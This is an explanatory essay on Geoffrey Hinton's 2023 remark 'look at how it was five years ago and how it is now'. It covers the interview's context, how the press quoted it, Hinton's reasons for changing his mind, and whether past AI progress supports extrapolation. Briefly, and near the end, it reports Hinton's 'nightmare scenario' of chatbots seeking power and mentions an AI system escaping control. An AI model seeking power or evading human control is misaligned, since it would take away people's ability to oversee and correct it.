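# Geoffrey Hinton's "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now"

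## What did Hinton say, and what was he talking about?

"Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now" is a remark about artificial intelligence (AI) by Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of the AI in use today. He made it in late April 2023, as he was leaving Google, in an interview with Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times. Metz's article, *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, appeared on 1 May 2023. Hinton continued, "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." People often quote the remark to explain why a founder of modern AI came to fear it. Hinton was extrapolating, which means estimating a future value by assuming that a past pattern of change continues.

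### Hinton and neural networks

Hinton was born in London in 1947 and went to Edinburgh as a graduate student in AI in 1972. He has worked on neural networks ever since. "For a long time, they didn't work very well," he said in a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh. His first supervisor there thought the whole approach was wrong. Hinton kept promising to give it up if he could not make it work in six months, and then kept needing another six. (He was lucky, he said, not to have told the man that it would take fifty years.)

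In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognised objects in images, now known as AlexNet, and large numbers of researchers switched to neural networks. From 2013 to 2023 he worked half-time for Google, according to his biography at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024, after the interview with Metz, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. When he compared 2018 with 2023, Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years, and by his own account progress had been slow for much of that time.

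A neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. These strengths, called weights, store what the network has learned. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe, because somebody writes down the steps and the computer follows them. A neural network's weights are set by training instead. The network starts with poor weights, takes in an example and produces an output, and the training program measures how far the output is from the right answer. Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to introduce, is the standard method for computing how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. The training program adjusts every weight a little and moves on to the next example, and over a great many examples the errors shrink.

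A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. During training, the right answer is the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. To write, the model predicts a piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again from the result. After the initial training, companies train the model further on people's judgements of its answers so that it behaves more like an assistant.

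By 2024, a large language model could have more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to the Nobel Prize explanation. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. He also tried a network with 100 units, but it was too much for his computer.

### The passage around the line

Metz published the interview as a news story rather than as questions and answers, so he chose the order of Hinton's remarks and wrote most of the words around the quotations. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduces the passage at some length.

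Just before the line, Metz describes how Hinton's view of these systems changed in 2022. As Google and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) built systems using much larger amounts of data, Hinton came to think that the systems were overtaking human intelligence in some respects, though he still thought them inferior to the brain in others. Metz starts the next paragraph by paraphrasing Hinton's view that AI systems become more dangerous as companies improve them, and the line follows directly. Metz then reports Hinton's opinion that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and drew Google into a race. Metz next describes Hinton's immediate worry, that a flood of false photos, videos and text would leave the average person unable to tell what is true.

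The link between progress and danger therefore comes from Metz's paraphrase. In the quoted words, Hinton only describes change and calls it scary. The paraphrase may well be faithful, since it would be strange if Hinton had meant something else, but it doesn't specify which danger he had in mind. It could be machines that outdo the brain, which come up in the paragraph before, or corporate competition and fake pictures, which come up in the next two.

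Later in the article, Hinton discusses AI becoming smarter than people, which he and most of his colleagues had believed was far off. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told Metz, adding that he obviously no longer thought so. This withdrawn estimate is the closest the article comes to a forecast, and Metz quotes no new figure.

People soon began quoting the line without its original context. In Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, Andrew Paul quoted it straight after a sentence about the arms race between companies and the lack of regulation, so "it" seems to mean the state of the industry. Metz had explained the word as AI technology. Neither version includes the question Hinton was answering. On 30 May 2023, the newspaper's podcast, The Daily, released a companion episode with Metz as the guest, *The Godfather of A.I.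 Has Some Regrets*, but people repeat the article's wording.

Hinton's three sentences don't specify a measure, a rate or a date. "The difference" could be in test scores, general knowledge, the computing power behind the systems or the amount of useful work they can do. Read literally, his words describe linear extrapolation, which adds the same amount of change for each equal period. But someone who thinks of progress as compounding will take him to mean exponential extrapolation, which multiplies by the same factor each period and soon gives much larger numbers. One further step of five years would end in the spring of 2028, but he did not say how many steps he meant or at what point things become frightening.

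He was a little more specific in another interview that week, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, where he compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with a human being. He said it had far more general knowledge than any person and could already do some simple reasoning, though not as well as people. "And given the rate of progress, we expect things to get better quite fast," he said, so people needed to worry. As far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but he thought they soon might be. This is recognisably the same argument, but here he roughly measures progress by comparing the systems with people in knowledge and reasoning, still without giving any numbers.

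### Five years ago, and now

Hinton left the comparison to his listeners. Five years before the interview was the spring of 2018, and one of the better records of what language systems could do then is *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, by Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. They collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from real school tests for pupils of roughly 8 to 13. They wanted questions that a computer could not answer by matching words, so they ran two crude programs over the whole set. One searched a huge collection of web text for a sentence containing the question and one of its answers. The other chose the answer whose words most often appear near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the "Challenge Set".

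One of these asks which property of a mineral a person can tell by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. Most children who know the words can work it out, but the programs could not, because no web page put the answer in those terms and because "mineral" often appears close to the wrong answer, "hardness".

Clark and colleagues then tested three neural models, including leading performers on earlier language tests. The models scored up to 61% on the easier questions, but on the Challenge Set none did significantly better than guessing, which with four options means about 25%. Language systems had already matched people on some reading comprehension tests by 2018, as the same researchers acknowledged, but the systems were easy to fool.

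Programs could also write stories of a sort. In May 2018, *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* introduced a system that wrote a premise and then a story to fit it. Human judges preferred its stories to those of a plain language model about 67% of the time. This result doesn't show how either program would have fared against a human writer.

In March 2023, about six weeks before the interview, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave GPT-4's score on the same Challenge Set as 96.3%. The best earlier score by another organisation's language model in a similar test was 85.2%, by Google's PaLM. The test conditions differed from those of 2018, as GPT-4 saw 25 sample questions with answers before each attempt. The questions had also been public for five years, so OpenAI checked its training data for leaked test items. Even so, test conditions are unlikely to explain a rise from guessing to nearly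 full marks. GPT-4 was also a general-purpose model, whereas the neural models of 2018 were designed for particular kinds of language test, and this gain in breadth may matter more than the gain in score.

The other abilities in OpenAI's report had no real counterpart in 2018. GPT-4 described, panel by panel, a picture of a smartphone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port, and explained that the joke lay in the mismatch. It also passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify, with 298 points out of 400. OpenAI placed that score in the top 10% of test-takers, and the score of its previous model, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%.

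The bar exam ranking needs a correction. Later in 2023, a researcher named Martinez reassessed it using more representative groups of test-takers. As summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), his results put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of the qualified group. These results are much less impressive than the headlines of March 2023 suggested, but they are still far better than guessing at questions for ten-year-olds, so "the difference" is smaller but still very large.

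GPT-4 was uneven in other ways too. It ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. OpenAI warned that it still made up facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. In April 2023, someone judging "how it is now" by school science would have formed a quite different impression of how far there was left to go than someone judging by hard programming problems.

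The science questions also show why it matters that Hinton didn't name a measure. GPT-4 scored about 71 percentage points above guessing. Adding the same difference for the next five years gives 167%, but the maximum score is 100%. Following his instruction would require a different scale, one where scores can still rise that much.

### What Hinton disputed

Hinton objected to the article on the day it came out, but not to this part of it. He posted on Twitter that Metz had implied that Hinton left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Some readers took this as an attack on the newspaper, and he softened it in two further posts, writing that perhaps he had over-reacted and that he was "just correcting a nuance".

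He kept to that position. He told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that they would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also said that he was 75 and it was time to retire. Two days after the article, he spoke at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said there that he did not think Google had done anything wrong in developing its AI programs.

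Hinton also complained at the same conference that the Times reporter had pressed him to express regret. Other outlets made the regret sound stronger when they repeated the story. Popular Science wrote that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, while Fortune (2023) reported without qualification that he regretted the work to which he had devoted his life. He did not correct the extrapolation, but anyone who quotes the article for his feelings about his career or his former employer should include these corrections.

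## Is the extrapolation why he changed his mind?

In the first months of 2023 Hinton came to believe that AI might soon outdo people, and that spring he left Google. In the Edinburgh interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. People often treat the extrapolation as the reason for his change of belief.

### How the press used the line

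Most outlets that quoted the line used it to show what Hinton feared. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) put it under the heading "What are Hinton's AI fears?" the day after the Times article. Newser used it to support the claim that the rapid improvement of tools like ChatGPT was itself dangerous. Seventeen months later, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Confino (2024) wrote in Fortune's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* that he "feared the rate of progress in AI as much as anything else", and then quoted the line.

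Hinton's reason for being afraid isn't necessarily his reason for changing his mind. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* linked the two, reporting that he had "recently started thinking differently" about brains and neural networks after seeing how far AI had come in five years. Metz's article describes the change of mind in one paragraph and the five-year comparison in the next, so a writer summarising it in a hurry could easily have added the word "after".

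Other accounts gave other reasons. The Decoder (2023) quoted the line to illustrate Hinton's worry about speed, but wrote that he changed his mind when he studied Google's and OpenAI's language models. Brown did not quote the line, and wrote that Hinton had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, attributed his exit to his age, commercial pressure and faster progress than he had expected. Even Confino, a few paragraphs after quoting the line, wrote that the "impetus" for Hinton's alarm was a chatbot that explained a joke.

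The line was often quoted, but among these articles only Smithsonian Magazine's clearly presents it as the reason he changed his mind. A dozen or so English-language articles can't show how the press in general used it, but they do show that some outlets handled his words loosely. DW and The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* both introduced the line by quoting Hinton as saying that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That phrase comes from an open letter Hinton hadn't signed, which called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

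### The joke, the painted rooms and the brain-like computer

Hinton had thought about AI's dangers before 2023, but mainly as a problem of bad people using good tools. In a 2016 interview cited in PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers*, he compared AI to a backhoe, which can knock your head off, though nobody would refuse to develop one for that reason. He also assumed that brains were better than neural networks. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator, he told Lazarus (2023) that he had believed this for all but the last of his 50 years in the field.

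When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton answered that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said, and he concluded that "this might just be a much better form of intelligence". He did not mention the past five years.

The joke mattered to Hinton because he had been telling people for years that AI would take a long time to be able to explain jokes. He had also made it up himself, so PaLM is unlikely to have copied an explanation from the web. It is weak evidence for anyone else because he couldn't later recall which joke it was.

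His second surprise came when GPT-4 solved a puzzle about painting a house. Some rooms are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms white, which is right because the yellow ones will have faded by then. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile from later in 2023, quotes his reaction to such puzzles: "That's way more reasoning than we thought these things could do".

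Many sensible ten-year-olds could solve the painting puzzle, though, and a machine that matches a ten-year-old has not surpassed the brain. Hinton needed another reason to think that the machines had the better design, and he says he found it in a research project that was going badly.

Hinton was trying to make AI use less energy. He told Lazarus that a brain runs on about 30 watts, while Toronto Life cites an estimate that ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day, enough for more than 30,000 homes. That would run about 1.4 million brains, but ChatGPT served many millions of people, so the comparison overstates the brain's advantage. Hinton looked for ways to compute more like a brain, on cheap, low-power hardware. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such hardware because it sends error signals backwards through the network and needs an accurate model of what every part does. In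 late 2022 he proposed a substitute that runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on made-up data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the made-up data.

As Hinton's AI became more like a brain, it used less power but performed worse. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told Toronto Life. According to TIME, it was a "slow eureka moment" that lasted through February 2023, when he came to think that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already" and was merely "not scaled up quite as big".

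Other accounts date the change differently. Metz put it in 2022, and Noema described an "epiphany" when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A change over several months could fit all of these, and Hinton may have told the story differently on different days. The accounts differ little in saying that he had thought the brain was the better machine and stopped thinking so.

### Why copies matter

Hinton set out the argument most compactly in the summary of a public lecture he gave at Cambridge that May, printed in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). It starts from the fact that engineers build digital computers so precisely that the same program does exactly the same thing on any suitable machine. This precision takes a lot of energy, but it lets a company copy a neural network's weights onto thousands of machines and run an identical network on each.

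Identical networks can divide up their learning. Suppose three copies of a network start with a certain weight at 0.50. Training on medical text would raise the weight by 0.06 in one copy, training on legal text would raise it by 0.01 in another, and training on poetry would lower it by 0.01 in the third. The training program averages these changes and raises the weight by 0.02, to 0.52, in every copy. It does the same for all the other weights. Each copy has then learned a little from all three kinds of text, though it was trained on only one, and because the copies are still identical, they can repeat the process.

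Hinton gave the BBC the example of 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". If 10,000 copies of a model each read 1,000 pages and pool their changes as they go, every copy ends up with weights that reflect ten million pages in the time one copy takes to read a thousand. A person reading 300 pages a day would need about ninety years to read that many.

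People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one person's head would be useless in another's. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil has to adjust their brain until they can produce something similar, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". He puts the rate at a few bits per second. Even at ten bits per second, dictating a single bit for each of a trillion weights would take about 3,000 years. Hinton also points out that a brain's knowledge dies with it, whereas anyone who has saved a network's weights can load them onto a new machine.

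He explained to Lazarus why so much shared experience would matter. A patient with a rare condition is lucky to find a doctor who has seen one case of it, but a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would have seen dozens.

The other half of the argument is about how models learn. Brown reports that Hinton told the EmTech Digital conference that language models knew about a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections. He put the models at about a trillion connections and the brain at about 100 trillion. On those figures, a model holds about 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person does. Hinton inferred that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses. This reversed his earlier view that AI would need about as many connections as a brain to reach human-level ability.

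### How well does the argument hold up?

The part about copying is well supported, because companies do train large models this way, with many machines working on different data and pooling their changes. But the comparison to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it overstates the effect. If only one copy in 10,000 is trained on some obscure fact, the averaging divides that copy's change by 10,000, and the network will probably have to be trained on the fact many more times before it retains it. The pooling also happens only during training, so GPT-4 could talk to a million people in a day without its weights changing.

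The claim about backpropagation is weaker. "A thousand times as much" is Hinton's impression, and nobody has measured it. A brain also uses its connections for seeing, walking, recognising faces and much else that a language model doesn't have to do, so dividing general knowledge by total connections underestimates how much the brain knows per connection.

The models have also read far more than any person. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words, which is roughly the scale of text companies used to train these models. A student who knows a thousand times as much after reading many thousands of times as much isn't obviously the better learner. If anything, people seem to get more out of each page. The copies already explain how a model gets through all that text, so its breadth of knowledge isn't separate evidence for a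 better learning method. It is still surprising that the knowledge fits into so few connections.

The brain may itself do something like backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz's *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reviews several models in which networks of neurons approximate the method, with each connection changing only according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. These models don't prove that real brains work this way. Hinton once argued that backpropagation's success made it more plausible that the brain does something similar. If he was right, the second half of his later argument fails, but the first half holds, because a brain that used backpropagation still couldn't copy its weights to another brain.

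A more basic objection is that being good at acquiring knowledge is different from being intelligent. In his Cambridge summary, Hinton moves from one to the other in a single sentence, saying that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". His remarks to the BBC about GPT-4's weaker reasoning show that he knew of the gap. It is also odd to compare a single person with a machine trained on much of what humanity has written. People pool their knowledge too, through books, schools and the division of labour, and the models acquired most of their knowledge from the results.

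None of this changed his view much. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a later talk at MIT, Hinton repeated both halves of the argument in nearly the same words and now claimed that chatbots could learn "thousands of times more than any one person". By 2026 he had some new evidence. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a summary of a podcast interview, he pointed to AI's recent progress on conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solving open problems in mathematics takes reasoning as well as knowledge, so this progress answers the objection about reasoning better than anything he could have cited in 2023. It does not show that the copying or the backpropagation is responsible for the progress.

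### Whether and when

The comparison with brains is a reason to think that AI can surpass people at all, but it doesn't show when. Even if digital learning is better in principle, it could take a century to build a machine that takes full advantage of it. The extrapolation is about how soon, and on its own it's no reason to expect AI to surpass people, because even very fast progress towards an inferior imitation of the brain could stop short of the brain. Hinton had believed for decades that neural networks were that sort of imitation. Once he gave up that belief, he had no particular reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, and five more years of it looked much more alarming.

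Hinton used both arguments, the copies and the rate of progress, in the BBC interview, which Taylor (2023) quotes at more length in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*. He used the copies to explain why chatbots "can know so much more than any one person". He brought up the rate of progress when he turned to reasoning, where the machines were still behind. In *We’ve discovered the secret of immortality*, an interview for The Guardian that Technology Times reprinted, Hern (2023) writes that Hinton first accepted that people were building something that could outthink them, and "the more alarming conclusions followed", among them that there were no longer 30 to 50 years to prepare. His new estimate was five to 20 years.

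TIME combined the arguments with a measure of model size. It noted that companies were enlarging their models so fast that the models might have 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain, in less than five years. That number would frighten someone who thinks digital intelligence is already the better kind and only needs to grow. But the projection is TIME's, and it is about size, which may or may not make models more intelligent.

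By Hinton's own account, the comparison with brains caused his change of mind, and the joke and the failed research project prompted it. He said so to Lazarus, TIME and Toronto Life. He also makes a version of the comparison in Metz's article, just before the famous line, when he suggests that the systems may be doing something "actually a lot better" than the brain does.

The pace of progress played some part. PaLM's explanation of the joke shocked him because it came years earlier than he had predicted, and someone whose forecast was that far off has good reason to expect later advances sooner too. But being surprised by a failed forecast is different from taking the change since 2018 and projecting the same amount forward. He has never had much faith in long forecasts. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes him from a podcast recorded after his Nobel Prize, in which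 he compares prediction to looking into fog, where you can see clearly for "maybe one or two years" and after that "you have no idea".

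## Does past progress show that progress will continue?

It seems odd for a man who thinks nobody can see more than a year or two ahead to be frightened by a five-year extrapolation. Whether Hinton was being inconsistent depends on what his argument needs, and he left most of it unsaid. In full, it goes something like this:

1. AI was much more capable in 2023 than in 2018.
2. The causes of that improvement, or others as strong, will persist.
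3. So AI will be much more capable again by 2028.
4. People's ability to control AI will not keep pace.
5. So there is reason to be afraid.

Hinton's argument assumes that the causes of AI's recent progress will persist, but he didn't state that assumption. GPT-4's results on school science and the bar exam are good evidence that AI had improved a great deal, but they don't show that the causes of the improvement will persist. A boy who is 138 centimetres tall at 10 and 170 at 15 has grown 32 centimetres in five years. We don't expect him to grow another 32 centimetres by 20, because we know that puberty ends. We have no earlier case that shows when growth like AI's usually stops.

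### Two measurements, several forecasts

Suppose AI scores 2 on some measure of ability in 2018 and 10 in 2023. Linear extrapolation adds another 8 and gives 18 in 2028. Exponential extrapolation multiplies by 5 again and gives 50. An S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens near a ceiling, gives about 11.9 if the ceiling is 12.

On the simplest kind of S-curve, the ratio of the score to the distance left to the ceiling grows by the same factor in each equal period. With a ceiling of 12, a score of 2 in 2018 leaves 10 to go, a ratio of 0.2. A score of 10 in 2023 leaves 2 to go, a ratio of 5. The ratio grows 25-fold in those five years, so it grows 25-fold again by 2028, to 125. The score is then 12 × 125/126, or about 11.9.

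| Rule | 2018 | Late 2020 | 2023 | 2028 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 every five years | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Multiply by 5 every five years | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 12 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 48.4 | 204 |

All four rules fit both measurements exactly. A third measurement halfway between them would not distinguish the straight line from the low S-curve, since both pass through 6 there. The S-curve with the high ceiling is also hard to tell from exponential growth until after 2028. A forecaster who doesn't know where the ceiling is therefore gains little from knowing that everything levels off eventually.

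GPT-4 nearly reached the maximum score on the school science questions, but that maximum is a limit of the test, not of the model's ability. When a model's score rises from 30% to 80%, its odds of answering correctly rise from 3:7 to 4:1, which is about a ninefold improvement. Another ninefold improvement would add only 17 points, bringing the score to about 97%, even though the model would have improved as much as before when measured by odds.

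The starting date matters too. In a talk on AI forecasts given before ChatGPT, Bergal pointed out that the previous 20 years included a long stretch with little progress, so extrapolating from all of them puts human-level AI much further away than extrapolating from the most recent five. Hinton had fifty years of experience to draw on and chose the five in which large language models took off. This would be cherry-picking unless a lasting change began around 2018.

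### Which rule did Hinton mean?

Taken literally, "Take the difference" describes linear progress, and Hinton is particular about such words. In a late 2024 talk, Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he complained that people use "exponential" to mean "a lot", and joked that the rate of misuse was "growing quadratically". He was talking to a reporter in 2023, not writing a formula, but he knew how to say that progress compounds.

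In January 2026 Hinton made the argument again on BBC Newsnight, this time with a longer period. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the interview, he argued that even linear progress would be transformative. He argued that ten years earlier, people would have laughed at the idea of an AI that could answer any question "at the level of a not very good expert", and that another decade at the same pace would bring abilities that seem "completely crazy" today. The summary uses the word "linear", which may not be Hinton's. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* covers the same interview and quotes him on the dangers, but doesn't mention the ten-year comparison. The comparison is very probably his, though, because he had made it in similar words a few weeks before, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

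Hinton has also used the exponential rule. eWeek's *A Stark Warning* quotes him as saying on CNN in December 2025 that "each seven months or so" AI becomes able to do tasks about twice as long, and that coding projects had gone from a minute's work to an hour's. Getting from a minute to an hour takes about six doublings, or three and a half years. Over the next three and a half years, adding the same number of minutes again would give projects of about two hours, while doubling at the same rate would give projects of 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

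The linear reading makes the better argument because it assumes less, only that the next five years will bring as much change as the last five did. Even that isn't guaranteed. Hinton told TMTPost that he was disappointed in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, because it was not nearly as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He had asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize. It wrongly answered no, and when he told it to try again, it replied that he was confusing the Nobel with the Turing Award.

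He added that this did not mean progress had stalled. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of another interview, reports that by October 2026 he had given a GPT model a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm. The model designed the experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that would once have taken a week. Extrapolating from the GPT-5 launch alone would have underestimated this progress.

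### Monkeys, iPods and scaling laws

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, called one version of this reasoning the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming to be making progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated the criticism in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Both wrote before Hinton made his remark, so they address this kind of reasoning and not his sentence.

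The comparison is a good one because the monkey would measure steady progress toward the moon until it reached the top of the tree. But most of the programs Dreyfus criticized applied hand-written rules to small problems, and they did stall. Neural networks have gone from labelling pictures to passing the bar exam to working on open problems in mathematics, becoming less narrow along the way. They may stall too, but they have already come much further.

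A newer version of the objection is that language models can't get much further without experience of the physical world. Hinton told TMTPost that he half agrees with Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about this. He thinks vision and a robot arm would make learning far more efficient but aren't strictly necessary. In his view, a language model taught many moves in a game will in effect learn a model of the board, even if it never sees one. If models do need more than language, developers can still add cameras.

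Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a different objection in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that exponential trends stop when they reach a physical limit or when nobody has a reason to pay for more. The storage on an iPod went from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod would have had about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017, but iPhones that year had at most 256. Brooks was also criticizing the reasoning in general, six years before Hinton spoke to Metz.

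Even if Hinton meant his sentence linearly, Brooks's objection still applies to the computing that drives progress. Hinton told Valence that neural networks had disappointed people for decades mainly because they were too small, and that the idea succeeded only with many connections, a lot of training data and "a huge amount of compute". In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the error by 10 to the power of −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so steady progress needs exponential growth in computing.

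The best reply is that both patterns have been very regular. Kaplan and colleagues' law held over a more than millionfold range. OpenAI used the same approach to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 1,000 to 3,000 times over five years. This evidence supports the unstated premise far better than two observations five years apart, because it includes many measurements and identifies a cause.

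Progress still depends on computing power continuing to grow. Hinton says in the interview transcript *Geoffrey Hinton* that business as usual will take AI "a huge way" if the industry can keep improving its hardware for another 10 or 20 years. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that the growth could end in several ways. The training data or the money might run out, companies might not get enough computing power, or the models might reach a hard limit, as an earlier method called the support vector machine did. In 2025 he described this as one of two possible futures, with the limit arriving after "a year or two", but it had not arrived by late 2026.

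In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, identified a weaker point in the argument. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care about what it can do, and no comparable law predicts when an ability will appear. OpenAI had conceded this in its GPT-4 report. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that companies could keep making models bigger for long. From late 2024, companies made large gains by rewarding models for reasoning their way to correct answers, so progress continued, but partly for a new reason. That is why the second premise needs the words "or others as strong". Those words make the premise more plausible but also harder to check, because nobody can plot the trend of an undiscovered cause.

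In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the gap between ability and adoption. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and they expect organisations to take decades to reorganise around AI, even if models improve quickly. In a follow-up that September, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They are criticising a whole style of forecasting, but their argument applies to some of what Hinton says about work. On CNN he predicted that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" in 2026, as Ma reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (2025), but an AI that is able to replace a worker may not actually do so. Hinton had already learned this from his forecast about radiologists. Slow adoption is less reassuring about a system that escapes control,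 since it could do damage from wherever it already runs. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people still decide how much power to give it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made essentially Hinton's argument with numbers in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He estimated that extra computing and better algorithms each increased effective computing roughly threefold a year, or tenfold together. Four more years would multiply it by about 10,000, so he expected another jump of the same size by 2027. His forecast is linear in stages of schooling and exponential in computing, so a linear rule and an exponential rule can describe the same progress.

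*Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture notes from the Australian National University, says the essay "has held up well". The stages of schooling are the weak part of the essay, because no scale shows that the distance from preschooler to high-school student equals the distance from high-school student to working scientist. Aschenbrenner also thought spending could not keep growing this fast much beyond the end of the decade.

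In 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton by name over his predictions, and Hinton answered him that October, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). Hinton's record is poor, with errors in both directions. He expected AI to take over the reading of medical scans sooner than it did, and expected general-purpose chatbots to arrive decades later than they did. These errors are a good reason to distrust his dates, but his 2023 sentence doesn't give a date.

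### Driving in fog

In Hinton's fog example, suppose 100 yards of fog removes 99% of the light from the car in front, and the remaining 1% is enough to see its tail-lights. Another 100 yards removes 99% of what is left, so one part in 10,000 gets through and the driver sees nothing. In clear air the lights dim more slowly with distance, and a car three times as far away looks a ninth as bright. Drivers expect lights to dim in fog as they do in clear air, so they go too fast and see the lights too late.

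Hinton told TMTPost that people can see a year or two ahead in AI fairly clearly and have "some chance" at three years, but "five years, it is too far". By this standard, he extrapolated too far ahead in 2023.

Anyone who knows the rate of exponential growth can calculate as far ahead as they like. The future becomes foggy when the rate is uncertain, because small differences in the rate compound. Take the invented measure at 10 in 2023, and suppose it will grow by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.6 a year. After one year it will be between 12 and 16, after five between 25 and 105, and after ten between 62 and 1,100. At five years a forecaster can no longer say which abilities AI will have, but every value in the range is at least double the starting point. The forecaster can therefore still expect a large change, as long as there are grounds for ruling out a stop, and those grounds have to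 come from the causes of progress.

Hinton can consistently expect a huge change without claiming to know what it will be, and this may be how he holds both views. On Newsnight, he looked back ten years to show how much might change. Talking to TMTPost, he looked back over about the same period to show how bad today's predictions will turn out to be, since at the time he would have said present-day chatbots were 30 years away.

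The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, interpreted Hinton's warnings similarly: "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know." Uncertainty can justify caution, as it does for drivers in fog, but it is a reason for fear only if there is some reason to think something dangerous is ahead. Otherwise, people would have to fear every technology whose future they can't predict.

### Why "more capable" might mean "scary"

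Chess programs have become far better than people, but hardly anyone is afraid of them. Hinton's worry therefore also depends on the premise that control won't keep pace with progress. He had a reason for that premise in the week of the Times article, when, Taylor reports, he described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power.

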